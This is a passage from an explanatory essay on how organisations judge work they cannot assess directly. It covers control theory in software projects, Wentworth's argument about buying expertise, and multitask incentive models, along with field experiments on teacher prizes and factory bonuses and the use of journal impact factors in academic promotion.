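| Clan control | None of these factors |

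An "interaction" means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here, the link between monitoring and behaviour control depended on how much the sponsor knew. That makes sense, because watching programmers is of little use to a sponsor who doesn't know what the programmers should be doing.

How much sponsors knew about software did not help to predict how much they used outcome control, which means supervising by measuring results. Sponsors who know little about software can find it harder to supervise developers by watching them, but that does not mean they have a result to measure instead. If they have none, they may have to leave the developers to manage themselves.

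Some later evidence supports the idea that behaviour control depends on knowing the right steps. Raghavan and Mahadevan (2024) studied software projects that used innovative and uncertain technology, where even experts can't be sure what those steps are. As one would expect from Ouchi's table, outcome control and clan control were associated with better project results, while behaviour control had no significant effect.

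Kirsch's survey is good evidence against a strong, general link between not understanding the work and relying on outcome control, but it can't rule out a modest one. The 96 answers came from only 32 projects, and participants in the same project were describing the same sponsor. With 32 independent cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a true correlation of 0.3 would often go undetected.

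### Cause and effect in these surveys

These studies all compared organisations or people as the researchers found them, so they can't establish what caused what. A sponsor who watches developers closely will learn something about software, and that knowledge may result from the control. Similarly, Eisenhardt points out that an organisation can deliberately design a simple job so that managers can easily observe it. Selling in a shop might be routine because the owner wanted to pay salaries.

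Closer supervision could also result from a project's importance rather than its sponsor's knowledge. A company might assign its most knowledgeable sponsor to its most important project and supervise that project more closely in every way. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow teams through a change of manager, ideally one made for reasons unrelated to the work.

Kirsch found that measurable outcomes were associated with outcome control, but this does not show whether the measures captured the quality that sponsors cared about. A sponsor who counts lines of code might tell a researcher that outcomes are measurable. Sales are close to a shop's goal, but "measurable" in a software project could mean that the system demonstrably works or merely that it was delivered by the agreed date.

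### Wentworth's argument about buying expertise

John Wentworth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2020 that hiring an expert often fails to help a manager who doesn't understand the work, because buyers can't reliably buy expertise they can't recognise.

Wentworth's main example, which also appears in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, is the death of Louis XV of France from smallpox in 1774. That year an English dairy farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and children by infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease that dairy farmers knew to prevent smallpox. The king could have offered an enormous reward for such a method, but faith healers and sellers of useless remedies would have come forward too, and he had no way to tell Jesty from the rest.

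Suppose that one in every hundred applicants has a remedy that works, and that the king's questions expose nine out of ten of the others. Out of a hundred applicants, that leaves one with a working remedy and about ten without one. If the king picks one of them at random, his chance of success is about 9%. A larger reward will attract more applicants, but it won't improve those odds unless it also raises the proportion with working remedies.

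Wentworth thinks software has the same problem. He argues that a start-up with no programmer among its founders will usually produce bad software, because the founders can't tell which programmers are good when hiring. He bases this on his own experience and gives no data. The founders can't solve this just by taking a course, since people who sell bad products also sell lessons in making them. Personnel staff who screen specialists for the US government have a similar problem.

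He also argues, rather cynically, that many computer security experts who can't secure anything make their living by helping companies look as if they have tried, which is useful if somebody sues. Such a company is buying legitimate evidence, much like Ouchi and Maguire's managers. It has little reason to find a better expert, so weak incentives and legal pressure explain its choice as much as ignorance does.

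### Track records, contests and work that is easy to check

Wentworth's readers proposed several ways round the problem. The most obvious is to look at results. The king didn't need to understand cowpox if he could pay for a trial that compared treatments. Others objected that the buyer then needs to know whether the trial was sound, because researchers can hide unfavourable results or analyse the data until something looks impressive.

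When the same kind of question comes up again and again, a buyer can do well without any expertise. Computer scientists have a simple method for this. Start by giving every adviser equal weight, follow the weighted majority on each yes-or-no question, and halve the weight of every adviser who turns out to be wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the total weight belongs to advisers who erred, so the total falls by at least a quarter. With *n* advisers, after the buyer has made *M* mistakes, the total is at most *n* × (3/4)^*M*. The best adviser, who has made *m* mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and this can't exceed the total. It follows that

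*M* ≤ 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *n*)

If the best of 1,000 advisers makes two mistakes, the buyer will make at most 28, however many questions there are. This guarantee is excellent for someone who makes thousands of small decisions and soon learns how each turned out, as a boutique owner roughly does. It is much less useful when mistakes can be fatal, as with Louis XV and smallpox, or when feedback is slow, as in a research laboratory that may wait decades to learn of its first mistake.

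Contests are another possible way to judge expertise one lacks. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians fought duels by setting each other problems. Today a YouTuber known as LockPickingLawyer shows how easily many popular locks open, and even viewers who know nothing about locks can recognise the skill. The objection is that a contest tests whatever is easy to display. The lock may not be the weakest part of a building's security, and someone who wins at solving problems may be bad at finding problems worth solving.

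One reader suggested a good solution, which is to use contest results to choose a first teacher and then look for a better one. The reader had wanted to learn a Chinese practice of movement and posture but couldn't tell real knowledge from nonsense. Tai chi had tournaments, so the reader found a teacher who had trained a champion, and eventually learned enough to recognise a better teacher on sight. A company could similarly use a programming contest to choose its first engineer and let that engineer judge the next candidates, so that it would need the proxy only once.

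Wentworth's argument is weakest where work is easier to check than to do. One reader gave the example of a colour-blind person with two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical. A friend says they are different. The colour-blind person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the friend whether they have changed places. A friend who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so after 20 correct answers the colour-blind person can be confident that the friend sees a difference, even without seeing it themselves.

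A manager who can't read code can check whether an invoicing program produces the right invoices. But the manager can't tell from using the program whether another programmer will be able to change it safely next year, and would have to ask someone who can read the code.

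## Teachers' test scores and factory piece rates: paying for what can be counted

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

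Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this dispute to introduce a new model of pay. Economic theory at the time implied that employers should use performance pay much more than they did, and it could not explain why so many contracts specify a fixed wage. Economists' models usually treated a job as a single task, so the main drawback of a bonus was that it exposed the worker to bad luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has several tasks, some of which nobody can measure.

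The employer in the model knows what each kind of work is worth, wants as much value as possible, and faces no legal or political constraints. The model therefore shows what we should expect if the only reason for using a proxy were that work is hard to measure.

### Two tasks and one test

Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test covers, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. This teaching is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school and costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂) in tiredness and lost time. The school sees only the test result:

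x = t₁ + ε

Here ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². The school pays a wage that is linear in the result:

w = αx + β

The base salary is β, and α is the bonus for each extra point. If *r* measures how much the teacher dislikes risk, an uncertain wage is worth its average minus ½rα²σ². The school and the teacher together therefore gain

B − C − ½rα²σ²

The base salary does not affect this total because it only moves money from one party to the other. The best α makes the total as large as possible, given that the teacher will choose the efforts that suit them best.

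In the formula for the best bonus, a subscript shows the effect of a little more effort. B₁ is the extra value of a little more t₁, and B₂ of a little more t₂. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ shows how much more tiring one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus, and obtain:

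α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of a little more tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces. Each unit of effort the teacher adds to the tested task reduces effort on the untested task by C₁₂/C₂₂. The denominator reduces the bonus to allow for risk.

To see how much each part matters, suppose both kinds of teaching are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1) and equally tiring (C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1).

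| How the two tasks interact | C₁₂ | Best bonus if the test is exact (rσ² = 0) | Best bonus if the test is noisy (rσ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| They compete for effort | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

When the tasks compete, the best bonus is only half as large, even if the test is perfectly exact. If untested teaching were also three times as valuable as tested teaching, the numerator would be 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the school would ideally pay teachers less for higher scores. Teachers could then earn more by deliberately lowering scores, so in practice the best bonus would be zero.

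The strength of a bonus should therefore depend on how well the employer can measure the *other* parts of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home renovation. Delays are common and very disruptive, and anyone can check a completion date, but homeowners' contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial construction being more standardised, which lets the buyer check the quality of the work as well. A homeowner who paid for speed might get a careless job. They admit it is also plausible that homeowners rarely offer the bonus because they often change their plans halfway through, which would cancel any deadline.

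### Why the best bonus can be zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is sometimes better than any bonus. Suppose a worker is content to work 40 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how they are divided between two tasks. The worker spends t₁ hours on the counted task and t₂ on the uncounted one, and the work is worth √(t₁t₂), so neither task has any value without the other.

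On a salary, the worker is willing to follow the employer's instructions. The employer asks for 20 hours on each task, and the work is worth √(20 × 20) = 20. If the employer adds even a tiny bonus for the counted task, an hour on that task earns extra pay and is no more tiring than an hour on the uncounted one. The worker moves all 40 hours to the counted task, and the work is worth √(40 × 0) = 0. A bigger bonus might persuade the worker to put in 50 hours, but √(50 × 0) is still 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

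An employer who pays a fixed salary has to trust the worker to do the task that isn't counted, much as the research laboratory in Ouchi's table trusts its scientists.

The example assumes that the worker switches completely. Few people would, because most take some pride in their work or worry about what a supervisor might notice. If the bonus moved only two hours from the uncounted task to the counted one and got the worker to stay an hour longer, the worker would spend 23 hours on the counted task and 18 on the uncounted one. The work would be worth √414, or about 20.3, slightly more than on a salary. If the worker instead spent 36 hours on the counted task and only 4 on the uncounted one, it would be worth 12. A weak bonus can therefore raise the value of the work in a job where a strong one would greatly reduce it, and only evidence about real workers can show how far they switch.

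### Baker's model, in which effort does not compete

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes any performance measure by two properties. One is risk, and the other is *distortion*, the gap between the effort a metric rewards and the effort that produces value. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version of the model in which the worker doesn't mind risk. The worker chooses efforts a₁ and a₂, which produce value y and a measured result p. Leaving out luck, these are:

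y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The weights f measure how much each kind of effort is worth, and the weights g measure how much each raises the metric. The wage is s + bp, where s is the salary and b is the bonus rate. Effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂², so working harder at one task does not make the other more tiring.

The worker therefore chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, comes to b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where f·g means f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² means g₁² + g₂². The surplus is largest when

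b = f·g / |g|²

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) compares this surplus with what the employer could achieve by paying for value directly. The surplus is a fraction cos²θ of that amount, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows. Paying for the metric is as good as paying for value if the arrows point the same way, and useless if they are at right angles.

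Suppose that both kinds of effort are equally valuable but the metric captures only one, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The best rate is 1. The worker then chooses a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, producing work worth 1 at a cost of ½, so the surplus is ½. If the employer could pay for value itself, the worker would choose a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1, producing work worth 2 at a cost of 1, so the surplus would be 1. The metric therefore achieves half the possible surplus, which matches cos²45°, since the angle between the arrows is 45 degrees. With no bonus, the worker in this model does nothing and the surplus is zero, so an employer with only this metric should use it.

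The share falls quickly as the counted effort matters less. With f = (0.2, 1) and the same metric, the share is 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, and the best rate drops to 0.2.

A metric can do badly on this test even if it closely tracks what the employer wants. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the economy. But earnings reflect only short-term actions, so a manager paid for them has a reason to neglect the long term. Similarly, if a school finds a strong correlation between test scores and later success before any money depends on the scores, it has learned little about how a bonus would work.

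Budde also extends the model to tasks that interact. If the cost of effort becomes ½a₁² + ka₁a₂ + ½a₂², then *k* plays the same role as C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. For f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), Budde's method gives a share of (1 − k)/2 and a best bonus of 1 − k. Effort here is measured from what the worker would do on a salary, since the bonus can reduce it below that level. When k is zero, the share is Baker's one half. It falls to a quarter when k is 0.5 and approaches zero as k approaches 1. When k is −0.5, so that each task makes the other easier, the share is three quarters. Whether a distorted metric is worth using therefore depends largely on how strongly the tasks compete. Researchers have tried to find this out in schools and factories.

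### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya. A random draw decided which schools took part, and Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared them with 50 others. Teachers at a school won together, for either high average marks on the district's exams or improvement in those marks. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary.

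A school might raise its average by keeping weak pupils away from the exam, so the charity gave absent pupils zero in English and 15 out of 100 in the other subjects, less than the 25 they could expect from guessing. It also counted only pupils enrolled at the start, so that schools could not gain by recruiting better ones.

| Outcome in the second year | Prize schools compared with the others |
|---|---|
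| Score on the formula for awarding prizes | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
| Pupils who sat the district exams | 7.0 percentage points more |
| Marks on the district exams | 0.14 standard deviations higher (weak evidence) |
| Marks on a separate exam with no prizes | No significant difference |
| Pupils who dropped out | No significant difference |
| Teachers' attendance | No significant difference |
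| Headmasters reporting exam-preparation sessions | 7.4 percentage points more |

A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. About two thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. Pupils who sat them scored 38 on average, while those who stayed away received about 13, so each additional pupil added about 25 marks, or two standard deviations. The share of pupils sitting the exams rose by seven percentage points, which raised the average by about 0.14 standard deviations. Better marks among those who sat the exams added about 0.08.

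Some of the better marks probably came from exam technique. The district exams were mostly multiple choice, and teachers used the preparation sessions to tell pupils not to leave blanks. The prize schools did no better on the separate exam, which mostly asked pupils to fill in the answer. However, the estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two exams could be chance, and Glewwe and colleagues can't rule out a moderate gain in learning. The teachers' own accounts are little help, because three quarters of those interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no difference.

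Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that the untested parts of education suffered, although opponents of test-based pay in America would have expected them to. This result fits Baker's model better than it fits the example of the 40-hour week. But teachers put their extra effort into activities with little educational value, such as persuading pupils to turn up for an exam, so the benefit was probably closer to the 4% case than to one half.

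The trial also gives some evidence about why teachers had fixed salaries. Kenya's education ministry based pay mostly on teachers' education and experience, and in the schools without prizes teachers were absent about 20% of the time. Absence is easy to measure, so measurement difficulty can't explain why headmasters tolerated it. Glewwe and colleagues think that headmasters had little to gain from enforcing the rules, and would have had to deal with aggrieved teachers and their powerful union. Headmasters in that position also have little incentive to judge teachers' work well. When a charity in India paid teachers for attendance and sent monitors from outside the school, attendance improved.

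### Broader gains in India

Another Indian trial, by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, is more favourable to test-based pay. They randomly chose which schools would pay teachers for improvements in test scores. According to Glewwe and colleagues, as in Kenya, scores rose and teachers held more exam-preparation sessions but came to school no more often. Unlike in Kenya, pupils also did better on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects for which teachers received no bonus.

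If these gains reflect real learning, the tested and untested parts of teaching may have helped each other, as in the row of the first table where C₁₂ is negative. A child who reads better will also find history easier. But some questions were multiple choice, so Glewwe and colleagues suspect that exam technique may have carried over to other subjects. The Indian teachers' training may also have differed.

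Another possibility, which fits the theory less well, is that a modest prize shared by a whole school encourages only easy ways of raising the score, while a strong reward for each teacher makes it worthwhile to teach better. If so, the Kenyan prizes failed partly because they were too weak. The two trials can't settle this because they differed in too many other ways.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

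Counting defects in a clock is much easier than telling whether a bonus has harmed a pupil's creativity. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who did simple jobs, such as packing clocks and alarms, at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. Managers recorded how many units each person finished, but they checked the quality of at most 5% of the units and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace it to the worker who made it.

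After a period of normal work, each worker spent one period with a bonus and one without. Half the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus first. The bonus paid them for every unit above an hourly target, which was 24% above normal output on average. In one factory it added about 40% to a day's pay. In the period without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

| Change in output from normal work | All workers | Workers on a flat hourly wage | Workers already on piece rates |
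|---|---|---|---|
| With the letter only | +9.4% | +21.1% | No significant change |
| With the bonus | +25.6% | +50.1% | +4.9% |

Quality fell as the theory predicts. The defect rate was 72% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. It nearly doubled among workers on a flat wage, while the change for those on piece rates was not statistically significant. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version. Working faster did not necessarily lower quality, since the letter raised output without a significant increase in defects once the researchers controlled for differences between workers.

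These are large increases in a small number. Defects averaged 1.2% of the possible maximum with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. If each unit had only one chance of a defect, 100 units with 1.2 defects would become 116 units with about 1.9, a gain of 16 units for less than one extra defect. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, the gain would disappear only if a defect cost about 25 times what the factory earned on a unit, or less if each unit could have several defects. Hong and colleagues found that output rose even after they subtracted the defects. Paying for quantity was probably a good decision for boxed clocks, but perhaps not for alarms that might fail to go off because of a defect.

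Workers on piece rates may have responded less because they were already working about as fast as they could. But the researchers did not assign the pay systems at random, so another difference between the factories could explain this. The factories chose piece rates or flat wages to suit their main products, then used the same system for nearly everyone. A box packer might therefore be on piece rates because that system suited the clockmakers, not because anyone had considered how to measure good packing.

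The experiment also shows that quality can be "hard to measure" just because nobody has paid to measure it. The researchers hired inspectors to do so, and the factories could have done the same if they had thought it worth the money.

Observation alone may be enough to protect quality when people are paid for quantity. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks whose quality managers could observe. In another experiment they cite, an economics journal paid its referees to send in their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, stayed as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

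Some firms use supervisors' judgement alongside performance pay. Lincoln Electric is well known for its piece rates, but Gibbons notes that about half of a worker's pay there is a bonus based on the supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

### The puzzle of strong bonuses

Holmstrom, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, advised that weak incentives, or none, may be best when a task is hard to measure (Baskin, *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*). He gave the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff who were paid for the number of accounts they opened created fake ones.

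The theory does support strong incentives in some jobs despite poor measurement. One solution is to divide the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, for a large bonus, and another does the rest on a salary. Another is to let the worker own whatever the metric leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that McDonald's and Burger King franchisees typically keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee, unlike a salaried manager, will lose money later if the restaurant gets a bad name, so the company can safely offer a strong incentive to sell.

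The staff at Wells Fargo and the mechanics at Sears, the American retailer, didn't own their employers' reputations either. The mechanics' commission depended on the profits from the repairs that customers agreed to. Gibbons cites evidence that they talked customers into unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the commission in 1992 as California officials prepared to shut down its repair business in the state. At Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the company.

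These companies couldn't simply pay for honest repairs or sound management because both are hard to measure. But that difficulty doesn't explain why they tied so much money to a poor substitute, when an employer like the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would have paid a salary or a small bonus. Either the people who designed the bonuses failed to foresee the damage, which Weinberg and Schulman's experiment with programmers might have helped them predict, or they stood to gain from a rising number regardless of the quality of the work.

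## Journal impact factors in academic promotion

Other academics usually decide whether a university promotes a lecturer. They read research papers as part of their job and could read the candidate's. Yet many universities direct them to consider the journals in which the papers appeared, and a number called the *journal impact factor*. The most obvious explanation is that committee members have little incentive to read the papers, since the university already employs people who can judge research. But they may also know little about the candidate's field, or want a number to protect them from accusations of bias.

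### What the impact factor measures

A journal's impact factor (JIF) for 2025 is

JIF = citations in 2025 to items the journal published in 2023 and 2024 / number of articles it published in 2023 and 2024

Eugene Garfield created the journal impact factor to help libraries decide which journals to buy. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) notes that Garfield thought it unsuitable for evaluating individuals or single articles.

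The impact factor is an average, and a few papers usually attract most of a journal's citations. Suppose two journals each published ten papers.

| | Citations to each paper | Impact factor | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Journal B | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | 4.5 |

Journal A's impact factor is twice Journal B's because of a single paper. If somebody picks one paper at random from each journal, the paper from B will have more citations 74% of the time. A committee that judges authors by the impact factor gives nine of A's ten authors credit for citations to the tenth author's paper.

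*Assessing scientists for hiring, promotion, and tenure* objects to the impact factor because only 10–20% of a journal's papers account for most of its score. Among physical therapy academics in the southeastern United States, *Research productivity of doctor of physical therapy faculty promoted* found no significant correlation between an article's citations and its journal's five-year impact factor.

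Some universities use the journal impact factor even when they have better information. McKiernan and colleagues quote an institute at Loyola University Chicago that multiplied each paper's citations by the journal's impact factor. A paper with 20 citations would score 200 in a journal with an impact factor of 10, but 100 in a journal with an impact factor of 5.

### How often promotion rules use it

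McKiernan and colleagues collected 864 documents on review, promotion and tenure (a permanent post) from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. They searched these for mentions of the impact factor and close equivalents such as "high-impact journal".

| Type of university | Number in sample | Share mentioning the impact factor |
|---|---|---|
| Research-intensive | 57 | 40% |
| Mainly master's degrees | 39 | 18% |
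| Mainly undergraduate | 33 | 0% |
| All | 129 | 23% |

Of the 30 universities that mentioned the journal impact factor, 26 had at least one document that supported its use, four had one that urged caution, and none prohibited it. Nineteen associated it with quality. These figures probably understate its influence, because the researchers did not count vaguer phrases such as "top-tier journal", which a committee member may well take to mean a high impact factor.

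*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers 532 policies for promotion to full professor, drawn from 190 academic institutions and 58 government agencies in 121 countries. The percentages below give more weight to countries with more researchers.

| Criterion | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| At least one quantitative measure of research output | 92% |
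| At least one qualitative measure of research output | 77% |
| Number of publications | 62% |
| Journal indexing | 43% |
| Quality of publications, judged without metrics | 28% |
| Citations | 27% |

Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions ‘rely too much on metrics’* reports that 73% of institutional policies in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries) mentioned "journal indexing", compared with 11% in the Global North. The term includes impact factors and simpler requirements, such as that a journal appear in a particular database.

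Only 28% of policies explicitly called for someone to judge the quality of the papers without metrics, which is low given that academics are expert readers. The true figure may be higher, because Lim and colleagues left out documents that relied on vague terms such as "excellence in research", and those may come from universities that leave the matter to judgement. They also recorded only whether a policy mentioned a criterion, so the figures don't show how much weight committees gave it.

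In the study, 89% of institutional policies in the Global North included a qualitative measure of research, but only 34% of national policies did. This is what we would expect if people further from the work rely more on counting, since a ministry can't read every candidate's papers. But the sample had only 24 national policies from the Global North, and in the Global South both figures were 61%.

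Lim and colleagues found that promotion policies varied more by region and national income than by discipline. Citation databases cover books and local-language journals badly, so a historian's work is harder to count than a biologist's, but this difficulty explains less of the variation in policies than we might expect. Disciplines did differ somewhat in North America, where 33% of life science departments mentioned the impact factor, compared with 21% of those in the social sciences and humanities.

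### The time it takes to read

*Most researchers would receive more recognition if assessed by article-level metrics* (Arabi, Ni and Hutchins, 2025) suggests that committees in biomedicine rely on journals because applicants send them more papers than they can read. A single post often attracts hundreds of applicants, each with dozens of relevant papers. If 200 people apply with 30 papers each, and a paper takes an hour to read, one person would need 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to read them all.

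A promotion committee, by contrast, is considering somebody the university already employs. One person could read all 30 papers in 30 hours, or the best five in an afternoon. Overload is therefore a weaker reason to use a proxy when promoting than when hiring, although a committee that covers a whole university may have many cases to decide.

Committee members gain little from spending even an afternoon reading a candidate's papers. Sitting on a committee counts as "service", and *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* (Schimanski and Alperin, 2018) reviews evidence that service does little for an academic's career. In one survey, heads of information science departments rated its importance in tenure and promotion decisions at 5.3 out of 10, against 8.3 for research. Staff at the University of Pittsburgh's School of Education estimated that service made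 up about 9% of the decision and research 66%. Professors on the committee work under the same promotion system as the candidate, so it makes sense for them to skim the candidate's papers and spend the time writing their own.

The most telling evidence for weak incentives comes from *How metrics affect peer review for academic jobs and grants* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Reymert, 2021), which surveyed cardiologists, economists and physicists. Only a minority gave metrics as a reason for considering a piece of research the best in their field, but a large majority said metrics were at least partly important when they assessed grant proposals or job candidates. They seem to know that metrics are a poor guide to good work, and to use them anyway when assessing others. However, they relied mainly on publication and citation counts, and those who scored well on such metrics were more likely to use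 them, so some may favour metrics because they benefit from them.

Academics read candidates' work when the decision seems worth the effort. Leiden Madtrics' *How important are bibliometrics in academic recruitment processes?* describes a study of confidential reports on the hiring of professors in four disciplines at the University of Oslo. Panels used metrics to screen applicants, but not to replace qualitative evaluation. *The use of metrics in academic recruitment* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about academic hiring more generally. Screening by metrics is a reasonable way to divide limited reading time, but it means that nobody reads the work of good candidates who fail the screening.

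Rich universities also have the resources to rely more on judgement. According to *Faculty appointments and the record of scholarship*, a 2013 article that discusses Harvard, elite American universities rely most heavily on confidential letters from well-chosen peers, a process that takes a lot of time. The people they promote may think metrics play a larger part. Of the 150 readers who replied to a 2010 poll by the journal *Nature*, three quarters thought that universities were using metrics in hiring decisions, while administrators played this down.

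### Judging work in another field

A promotion committee may have no expert on the candidate's work. A chemist who studies catalysts can read a colleague's paper on proteins, but may not know whether the result is surprising or the method is right. UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think* (2024) says that colleagues at the same university are usually not experts on a junior researcher's work. That is why American universities have been asking outside specialists to write letters about candidates for more than 80 years.

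When a promotion committee can't judge a paper itself, the journal's name is some evidence of the paper's quality. Before a good journal accepts a paper, two or three specialists have normally read it and an editor has considered their reports. By using the journal's name, the committee relies on their judgement. However, Schimanski and Alperin note that editors also choose papers for their apparent novelty and importance, so the most prestigious journals don't necessarily publish the best research.

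*Ten Simple Rules for Getting Ahead as a Computational Biologist in Academia* warns candidates that reviewers who don't know their work well will often judge it by the journals it appeared in. It advises people with papers in *Nature* and *Science* to let reviewers go on making this mistake, and everyone else to supply citation and download figures.

Nielsen observes in *Scientific Performance Assessments Through a Gender Lens* that most heads of department and assessors have little or no training in the statistics of publication. They may understand a paper's methods well and still not realise how little they can infer about it from its journal's average citation rate.

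Lack of expertise therefore plays a larger part than one would expect from the make-up of these committees. But universities already use outside letters to remedy this, so a committee that collects them and still looks up the impact factor must have another reason for doing so.

### Protection against charges of favouritism

Academics often have to judge people they have worked beside for years. Lim and colleagues say that metrics appeal partly because people believe that metrics are objective and therefore limit favouritism. Nielsen interviewed 24 heads of department at a Danish university and examined 44 reports on candidates for associate professorships. Nielsen says that metrics help managers present the university as treating men and women alike, because metrics standardise the criteria and make decisions look transparent and accountable.

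Some scholars argue that open criteria help women, who can point to their record and claim the promotion they have earned. Nielsen accepts this possibility but thinks the metrics may also hide bias, since they take no account of career breaks or domestic responsibilities. Using metrics can protect a committee from complaints even if its decisions are no fairer.

Where national policy sets the criteria, the committee may have no choice. Universities also have external reasons to care about journals. The Shanghai ranking of world universities, for example, gives points for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. A university that wants to rise in the ranking benefits from a paper in either journal whatever the paper's quality, so the journal's name is no longer just a proxy for quality.

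Academics may overestimate how much their colleagues care about journal impact factors. *Why we publish where we do* (Niles, Schimanski and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 338 academics at 55 North American universities, 65% of whom had served on a promotion or tenure committee. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents rated the impact factor's importance to their own choice of journal at 4.29 on average, but thought their peers would rate it at 4.77. Staff without tenure rated it at 4.61, and tenured staff, who usually make up the committees, rated it at 4.18.

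If the respondents were typical, they overestimated how much their peers care about prestige. Some may have understated their own interest in it, and only about a fifth of those invited took part. But the result fits what Braganza calls lock-in. A junior researcher who thinks little of impact factors will still pursue high ones if the committee seems to care, and a committee member may cite them to persuade colleagues who don't care much about them either.

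### How well metrics match expert judgement

McKiernan and colleagues list studies that compared impact factors with signs of careful research. In social and personality psychology, the journals with the highest impact factors tended to publish studies with smaller samples. An analysis of clinical trials found that a journal's impact factor did not significantly predict how many of ten quality criteria a trial met. Another study found no significant correlation between impact factor and whether results could be reproduced. The list is a selection, and McKiernan sat on the steering committee of a campaign against the impact factor, but the studies cover several fields.

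Arabi and colleagues compared journal impact factors with citations to individual papers, using the profiles of 50,422 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They called a journal prestigious if its impact factor was at least 15. They then looked for papers, in any journal, that had more citations than the median paper in a prestigious journal, after adjusting for field and year. About 65% of researchers would get more recognition if committees counted these papers instead of papers in prestigious journals, and about 5% would get less. Roughly half the researchers had never published in a prestigious journal.

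If influence is measured by citations, committees that look only at journals may recognise as little as 10–20% of influential work. Citations are also a proxy, however, and a controversial or fashionable paper can attract many of them. The study shows that the impact factor is a poor substitute for a paper's citation count. Because the count is just as easy to look up, committees cannot easily justify using the impact factor to save time.

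In Britain's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, which helps to decide how much research money each university gets, expert panels read and graded about 190,000 pieces of research. The rules barred them from using impact factors. *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 report by James Wilsdon and colleagues, compared the grades of nearly 150,000 of these pieces with 15 metrics, including citation counts and journal-level measures similar to the impact factor. Individual metrics gave significantly different results from the panels, and the report concluded that they could not replace peer review.

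Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman replied in 2019 that the report had made the comparison at the wrong level. The exercise exists to fund institutions, and errors about single papers partly cancel out across a whole university. At that level, they found that metrics agreed quite well with the panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health. Averaging also makes output counts more useful for a thousand developers than for one, but it helps a promotion committee much less because the committee is judging one person.

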